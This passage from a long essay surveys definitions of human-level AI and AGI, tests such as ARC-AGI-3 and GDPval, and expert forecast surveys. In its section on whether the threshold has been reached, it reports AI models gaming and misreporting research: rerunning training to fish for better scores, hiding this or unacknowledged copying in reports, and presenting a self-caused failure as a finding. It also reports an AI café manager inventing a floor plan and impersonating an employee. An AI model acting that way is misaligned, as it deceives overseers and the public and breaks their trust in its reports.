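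The formula also doesn't specify a human-level score. Legg and Hutter didn't know how a person would score, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher, since much of the brain is specialised for handling signals from the human senses. Even a perfect estimate of a machine's Υ wouldn't show whether it had reached the human level unless somebody also estimated Υ for people.

François Chollet objected to definitions based on how well a system performs, because developers can raise performance with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. His definition accounts for the system's initial knowledge, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks were from anything it had practised. If two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a game,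 one after 50 rounds and the other after five million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests built on Chollet's idea, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". In its third test, ARC-AGI-3, the player enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that some models from earlier in 2026 scored below 1%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra later reached 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. Its best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes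 it chose to write.

Whether Astra performed as "efficiently" as people depends on whether efficiency is measured in actions or money. With its reasoning retained, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, enough to pay for around a thousand human attempts, since ARC Prize paid people less than $20 for each game they tried.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions of this type can become too narrow, so that the test measures a talent for one kind of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it's all people mean by the word. People also want more than efficient learning from a human-level machine, just as a patient cares whether a surgeon can operate, not how few operations the surgeon needed to learn.

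### DeepMind's levels

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes a 2024 interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time". Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already proposed replacing the single threshold with a series of levels, like those engineers use for self-driving cars. They rate a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and on generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

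| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
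| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Level 0, below these, is for things like calculators that involve no AI. A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. In 2023, the best language models were Competent at writing short essays and simple programs, but Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall because they did worse on most other tasks.

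People who argue about AGI often have different levels of the grid in mind. Morris and colleagues matched most earlier definitions to Competent AGI, but thought the definition in OpenAI's charter was closer to Virtuoso. One researcher could therefore call a machine AGI while another thought the same machine was two levels short.

But the grid doesn't define where each level begins, because Morris and colleagues didn't list the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the grid has five grades of performance above level 0 but treats generality as all or nothing. They grade generality as well in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

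### Ability profiles

Psychologists have tested general intelligence in people for more than a century, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers debated the subject largely without referring to this work. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues based their definition on that research in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd contrasts their specific list of abilities with the vague "wide range" of tasks in DeepMind's definition.

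The list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

| Ability | An example of what it involves | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
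| Reading and writing | Finding the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Putting a short list of nonsense words in order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarising a story it read yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without making any up | 4% | 4% |
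| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judging whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copying text against the clock | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, also relied on the published scores. The 57% score is therefore a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, which are much more capable than GPT-5.

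Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. A language model can hold a whole book in its context window, the text it can use at one time, and retain none of it the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and search tools "capability contortions" when developers use them to make up for a poor memory. They think these workarounds make AI look more general than it is and won't be enough for work that builds on weeks of experience.

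Adding the scores is the weakest part of the method. A system could reach 90% with no long-term memory, a gap Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to using an average because high scores in some areas can hide low scores in others. If testers used a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, GPT-5's single zero would reduce its total to zero. That seems too harsh on a model that could do so much, but it shows how much the total depends on the way the scores are combined.

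Tests designed for people can also mislead when a machine takes them. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, points out that their designers take for granted the basic abilities that all people share. A law exam, for example, doesn't check whether the candidate will remember the client's name next week.

A newer framework from Google DeepMind, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, deals with some of these problems. They thought earlier tests left out parts of human thinking and lacked reliable comparisons with people. Their framework covers ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), problem solving, social cognition, and executive functions such as planning. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and to a representative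 sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues don't combine these percentages into a total. They say a system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, one above the median on all ten can match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in it. So far this is only a plan, and their example profiles describe imaginary systems. They also say there are large gaps in the tests available for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

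### One imaginary system under eight definitions

A hypothetical system does 95% of desk tasks as well as the median worker who does them. It has no body and remembers nothing from one session to the next.

| Definition | Does the system meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Probably, if the test is short | It only has to remember the conversation so far. Judges who came back the next day could catch it. |
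| Employment test | No | It can't clean a room or help a roofer, and many desk jobs require remembering things for months. |
| OpenAI's charter | No | It matches the median worker rather than outperforming people, and it needs someone to brief it again every session. |
| Universal intelligence | No answer | The formula gives a score but has no mark for the human level. |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Probably not | It can't build up a new skill over several weeks, as people do. |
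| DeepMind's Competent AGI | Disputed | It needs no body, and 95% is surely "most" tasks. But a general system should be able to learn new skills, and this one forgets them. |
| Ten-ability score | No, 90% at most | It gets nothing for long-term memory storage. |
| Ten-faculty profile | No | It falls below the human median for memory. |

The machine's owners could give it a notebook, a file that it updates at the end of each session and reads at the start of the next. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, so the machine might then reach the median for memory, though the people in the comparison should be allowed notebooks too. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the notebook another contortion. Whether the machine has reached the human level could therefore depend on whether testers count the notebook as part of the system.

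A system could also do 95% of tasks without being able to do any job in full. This would happen if every job consisted of twenty equally common tasks and the system could do all but one task in each.

### Choices that move the bar

Much of the disagreement comes from whom researchers compare the machine with. Morris and colleagues use people who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues use adults in general. Few adults can draft a contract, so a system could beat the median adult at it and still be worse than nearly every lawyer. But no single person matches the median professional in law, accounting and programming, so a machine that did would have a wider range than any human. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid requiring such a wide range by comparing AI with one well-educated adult rather than with everyone's combined knowledge. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI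 research* (2025) lists a stricter definition, on which AGI must beat the smartest people at every cognitive skill.

The choice of definition affects how much human-level AI would help with uploading. An AI that only just matched a well-educated adult would still have to learn neuroscience before it could work on brain emulation. One that matched skilled workers at most cognitive tasks would probably know enough to start at once.

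Physical work matters for uploading too, because somebody has to preserve, cut and scan the brain. Nilsson's list of jobs includes manual labour, but a system can qualify without a body under the two DeepMind frameworks and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Morris and colleagues observed that robots lagged behind other kinds of AI, so including physical work in the definition will usually mean a later date for human-level AI.

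Most of these definitions leave out cost, though some expert surveys include it in their questions. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGIs because they could do so many kinds of tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that writing code or doing mathematics isn't enough if the answers aren't reliably correct. Small error rates add up over a long task. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete twenty steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time, if the errors are independent and it can't correct them. People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison of reliability has to include how often people and AI systems notice and fix their own.

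Finally, a definition can be about what a machine can do or what people use it for. Morris and colleagues prefer ability, because law, custom or safety concerns might keep a capable machine out of use. They admit that the two can also differ for other reasons. For example, they rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write prompts that got the best out of it.

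OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly based their definition much more on actual use, treating AGI as an AI that could earn $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. Profit would be an especially poor guide to when uploading becomes possible, because a company could own an AI able to do the necessary neuroscience but make its money from something else.

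## Whether the threshold has been crossed, and whether there is one

Some researchers think human-level AI already exists. If they are right, the claim about timing is already true, since nobody has uploaded a person. But the claim that human-level AI leads quickly to uploading would then be hard to maintain, because researchers still can't emulate a worm. Other researchers think today's systems fall well short of people, and some doubt that there is any single level to reach.

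### The case that human-level AI already exists

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered that it does. The four are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They concluded that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

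According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, Chen and colleagues use three tiers of evidence rather than a single test. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think the best language models have passed the first two tiers, and that this is enough, because hardly any human makes a revolutionary breakthrough either. We judge one another in much the same way, deciding that a colleague is intelligent without giving her every possible test.

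Since the comment appeared in February 2026, AI has produced mathematics that belongs in the superhuman tier. It has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to METR's *Q* (2026), a collection of quotations from an organisation that tests AI systems, this began when an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked the company's model, Claude, to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to it. An OpenAI model has also resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down (Naam, *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*). Both were among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a reward of a million dollars.

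Test scores have risen just as fast. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and in early 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of those in its hardest tier. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, solved 88%. In software, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test made of real programming problems. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, considers that about the highest score possible, because some of the questions are faulty. He adds that most of the people he meets at leading AI companies now write all their code through AI.

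OpenAI's GDPval test covers more kinds of work. Its tasks were designed by people from 44 professions, including estate agents and financial advisers, who each had at least 14 years' experience. Graders compare a model's answer with a human professional's. In September 2025 the best models won about 40% of these comparisons. By July 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, graders preferred the human's answer to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. AI systems did the later grading, and people might have been less generous. But less than a year earlier, AI graders had preferred the human answers, so the models have clearly improved a great deal.

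OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, drew a similar conclusion when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as saying that people may look back and decide that AGI was created "about this time".

An older argument is that generality matters more than skill. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared language models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but we now call it the first general-purpose electronic computer because engineers could program it for many kinds of calculation. On this view, the tasks that language models do badly are no objection, because later models will do them better. That is a good reason to call the models general, but a weaker reason to call them human-level, since computers were general-purpose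 long before they were fast and reliable.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, makes the related complaint that Chen and colleagues begin with general intelligence and slip into talking about AGI. This matters because many people use "AGI" for a machine that could replace human workers, and a system could be generally intelligent without being able to do that.

### The case that it doesn't exist yet

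Most of the evidence that AI has not crossed the threshold comes from long tasks in which nobody can quickly check whether the work is going well. Scientific research is the most relevant example, because AI would have to do research to speed up brain emulation.

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, tested whether models could invent something as good as a recent human invention (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human invention was SDPO, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The test used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen SDPO. Each model got 3,000 hours on specialised chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. Each had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results.

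Epoch then compared each model's gain over the existing method with SDPO's. (If the existing method had scored 50 and SDPO 60, then 15% of the gain would mean a score of 51.5.) On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

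Both models also wrote misleading reports. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report didn't mention them. A laboratory using these models for research would have to check everything they claimed.

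Newer models did better but still didn't match SDPO, although they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one.

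This test covers only one invention and sets a high standard. SDPO was good enough to publish, and most human researchers given the same budget would probably not have found anything comparable, so an AI could fail to invent it and still be as good as an ordinary researcher. Failing to reproduce it from the paper would be stronger evidence that the AI falls short, because a competent researcher can often do that.

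AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment with more open questions. Its team gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions from two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them because of tests on poor or artificial data. They stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. When their own automatic reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but that wouldn't explain why the agents ignored an explicit limit on length.

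Tests on ordinary office work give similar results. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders judged models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, by the standards they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports on those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard for an employee.

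Running a business is harder still. 80,000 Hours describes two real businesses that the company Andon Labs has put under AI management. The AI running one of them, a café in Stockholm, hired two baristas and arranged the electricity and broadband. It also made up a floor plan for its outdoor seating application, ordered 120 eggs for a café that can't cook eggs, and impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol licence. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés fail under human owners too, so the losses alone don't show that the AI is worse than people, and the mistakes are better evidence. These results date from July 2026, and newer models might avoid some of the mistakes.

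### Superhuman and subhuman at once

The evidence on both sides is sound. Models of the same generation can solve famous problems in mathematics and still make mistakes like ordering eggs for a café with no stove. Researchers often call this unevenness "jagged" ability.

AI ability is uneven even within a single kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents, working on their own, completed 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The best models also have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra has the highest mathematics score on record but trails Fable 5.1 on software.

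Much of the unevenness comes from how companies train the models. If a computer can check an answer automatically, a company can let a model attempt millions of problems and reinforce whatever worked. This method suits proofs and programs. Business decisions are harder to check because their effects may take months to appear, and even then nobody may know whether another choice would have been better. Naam expects superhuman ability in the fields where checking is easy and thinks it has already arrived in some of them, while the same models still struggle to learn from experience.

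An average score can also hide uneven reliability. A model that scores 70% might do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, in which case an employer can safely hand those tasks over, or it might have a 30% chance of failing any given task. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, points out that the usual tests don't distinguish between these cases. His team found that accuracy rose sharply over about two years, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

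METR's measure of AI progress has the same difficulty. It tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a human professional. By July 2026, the best models had reached 12 to 24 hours. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's rule of thumb is that the models always complete about a third of such tasks, sometimes complete another third and never complete the rest. More attempts help only with the tasks they sometimes complete.

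People's abilities are uneven too, but someone who can prove a new theorem can usually also notice that a café has no stove. With AI, strength in one area is a much poorer guide to strength in others. The date of human-level AI therefore depends heavily on how many abilities must reach the human level. If most are enough, it may have arrived already. If all are required, the strongest will be far beyond any person by the time the weakest catches up, so no AI will ever have matched people in every ability without far exceeding them in some.

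Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, objects to the idea of general intelligence. He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised. People are poor at chess compared with a cheap computer, and they seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine problems they are unable to think about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. No mind is best at everything, but Hassabis thinks a brain could in principle learn almost anything a computer can, given enough time, memory and data.

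LeCun's argument is a good reason not to treat the human level as the natural endpoint of intelligence, but it doesn't show that the level is meaningless. A machine can match people across the range of things people do, however narrow that range is. LeCun accepts that machines will eventually do so, though he doubts that language models alone will get them there.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2025, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it wouldn't matter much if a company did build AGI. They ask why, if AGI is so momentous, its arrival wouldn't be obvious. They think crossing an agreed threshold would cause no sudden change in AI systems or their effects, so a company's announcement would give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

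Their main reason is that useful technology takes a long time to spread. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The large gains came from rearranging the whole factory around the assembly line, which took 40 years and required changes in training, hiring and law. Narayanan expects AI to spread in a similar way, over decades.

In his 2026 talk he separated four things that people often expect to arrive together: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. None of them guarantees the others. A superintelligent system could design a cancer drug, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. He agrees that AGI is already here in one sense, because he thinks today's models could transform the economy over the next couple of decades even if they never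 improved. But he thinks humanlike AI is a long way off, mainly because models lack creativity.

That last judgement looks shakier than the rest. Narayanan said that language models were nowhere close to finding the surprising links between unrelated fields that people associate with great discoveries, though he allowed for a few exceptions in mathematics. Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. According to 80,000 Hours, the disproof used a method from a distant field that most specialists in the problem would never have come across. The Riemann and Navier–Stokes results have since added to the exceptions. But all the exceptions are in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so his doubts about other fields could still be right.

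A rough threshold can still be useful for planning. The law treats people as adults at 18, although nobody changes much on that birthday, because courts and employers need a fixed age. Forecasters also need to name an event before they can estimate when it will happen. 80,000 Hours uses AGI in this way. It says that an AI-run shop that made a profit and competed with human managers would be a sign that AI was close to doing whole jobs.

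Particular tasks may also have real thresholds. Hong and colleagues point out that work meeting 65% of the requirements still fails, because somebody has to find and fix the mistakes. Once a model meets all of the requirements, people can hand the task over. This has already happened with making basic charts, a task that Epoch removed from its test and now partly automates.

The same thing could happen to a whole research project. If AI can do 95% of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, the project can go at most twenty times as fast. At 99% the limit is a hundred times, and at 100% human labour no longer sets a limit, although experiments still do. So progress could speed up sharply as AI takes over the last few kinds of work, even if its abilities improve smoothly. This is a better reason to watch for a threshold than any definition of AGI. It also applies to brain emulation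 more directly than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the economy, because a single laboratory can adopt a new tool without waiting for other businesses to reorganise.

### Who is moving the bar

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse their critics of changing the standard. Chess once seemed to require intelligence, then conversation did, then original mathematics. Each time a machine succeeded, critics decided the test had never been a good one.

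In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", according to Scientific American. Today's language models can discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, but they can't grease a car without a robot body. An AI manager that impersonates an employee to get an alcohol licence is perhaps beginning to play office politics. Critics who now require original research are asking for more than Minsky did in that respect, since his list mentions neither proving the Riemann hypothesis nor inventing a training method.

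Critics reply that the old tests were poor proxies for the other abilities of people who passed them. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why high scores overstate what AI can do at work. Developers often choose test questions that separate new models from older ones rather than from people, prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and sometimes train models for the test. According to Live Science, ARC Prize doesn't treat Astra's near-perfect score on its games as proof of AGI either, because the games, unlike the world, are closed puzzles with fixed rules.

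Both charges are partly fair. The failures at office work and research are real, so critics haven't simply invented new demands to avoid admitting defeat. But if a critic rejects every test after a machine passes it, nobody can check the critic's claim. The remedy is to say beforehand what result would count, as 80,000 Hours did with the profitable shop.

Supporters can also use a less demanding definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most valuable work. In October 2026, a month after Brockman's remark, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI still described people as central to its research. The success rate on such tasks had doubled since March, so the charter's standard may not be far off, but these figures don't show that Astra has met it.

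### Which disagreements are about facts

Some of these disputes would continue even if everyone had a complete record of what today's models can and can't do, because they are about words. Chen and colleagues could still call the models generally intelligent, and someone who thinks AGI must be able to hold down a job could still refuse to call them AGI. LeCun and Hassabis could still disagree about the meaning of "general", a dispute LeCun himself has described as largely one of vocabulary. Whether a machine must match the median adult or the median expert is also a choice, though it affects what people can infer from the label.

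Other disputes are about facts nobody has yet established. One is whether AI's performance on messy work is catching up with its performance on well-defined tasks or falling further behind. 80,000 Hours considers this one of the most important unanswered questions in forecasting AI, and says no existing test can settle it because the two kinds of work are too different to measure on one scale. Another dispute is whether models fail at open-ended research because companies haven't trained them for it or because the models lack something that more training won't supply.

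Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AGI is not a milestone is a forecast, although it sounds like a point about definitions. They predict that no level of ability will bring a sudden change, and events could prove them wrong. If AI systems took over the last human parts of AI research and progress then became several times faster, that would be a milestone, whatever people called it.

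## When experts expect human-level AI

People who disagree about whether human-level AI exists can still estimate when a machine will meet a particular description of it. Researchers have collected such estimates for more than a decade. Because the descriptions and the respondents differ, two estimates can be decades apart without contradicting each other.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI.

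AI Impacts has since run a larger survey four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025), describes the third round. In October 2023, that round drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before.

Under this survey's stricter definition, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. They also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

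Other respondents answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Their answers put the chance of this at 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

AI Impacts collected answers for a newer round of the survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

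| When AI Impacts asked | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. In 2023, Grace and colleagues invited researchers from six venues instead of two, but those from the four new venues gave similar answers to the rest, so the larger sample doesn't explain the thirteen-year shift. Events in AI between the two surveys, including the launch of ChatGPT, are the more likely cause.

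However, forecasts for the 32 tasks covered by both surveys, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average. Researchers had changed their minds about human-level AI in general much more than about the steps that might lead to it, which suggests that the 2047 date reflects a broad impression of progress more than a calculation.

For uploading, researchers' expectations about what follows HLMI matter as much as the date they expect it to arrive. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 298 people estimated the chance that HLMI, once it existed, would make technology improve dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast. The median estimate was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. So the typical respondent thought the kind of speed-up Karnofsky describes was likely to come eventually, but not straight away. If they are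 right, uploading could lag decades behind human-level AI even if AI does most of the work of developing it.

### Why similar questions give dates 69 years apart

The gap between the forecasts of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor is strange because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do everything a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, they can do the surgeon's job. Full automation of labor should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and perhaps sooner, since some tasks aren't part of anyone's job.

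No respondent had to hold both views, because 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and a different 774 answered the one about full automation. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had much the same opinions, and the difference between their answers probably comes from the questions.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed. And before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is so hard to automate may well give a later date than someone asked about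 "every task".

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain the gap, but respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some may also have misread the question as including deployment.

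Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Hanson's estimate of centuries came from asking the same question. If progress continued at the same pace, the median answer implied that human-level performance in the respondent's area was another 19 years away, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. But each answer covers a single area, and HLMI would require human-level performance in all of them.

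Even if respondents meant 2116 literally, it would be a poor guide to when AI could take over brain emulation research, because machines could learn to do neuroscience before some other jobs.

### How the form of a question changes the date

AI Impacts also asked for dates in two ways. Half of the people who got the HLMI question gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years framing).

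In 2023, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of human-level AI 17 years away, in about 2040, while those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. That difference is larger than the whole shift in forecasts between 2022 and 2023. Settled beliefs would produce the same forecast under either framing, so many respondents probably have no exact probabilities in mind and work them out from the numbers in the question. The shift since 2022 still looks real, because even the 34-year forecast is shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022.

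The published date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three estimates, which gives that person's chance of HLMI by any year, and then averages the curves. The headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the average for 2040 is 50%, though neither thinks the odds are even. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. So 2047 isn't a consensus among researchers, and another analyst could get a different date from the same answers.

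### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel instead of drawing a new sample each time. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth wave of questions, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

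In this wave, AGI meant a commercially available AI system that met two conditions. It had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, judged by how well people did them in 2025. Running it could cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same post defines AGI differently, as AI that outperforms the best human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

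The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the experts give an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the odds become even in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough, because the two medians may not come from the same person.

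The panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year when this would happen, rather than when AGI itself would arrive. This gives a disputed question a definite answer, but it may make the date later. A panelist who expects a machine to meet both conditions in 2040 might not expect most of the panel to agree that it has until 2045.

Experts' predictions of how other panelists will answer are also easy to misreport. The institute first presented one such result as an ordinary probability, then reworded it after criticism in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the EA Forum. It now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" progress as the best description of AI in 2030.

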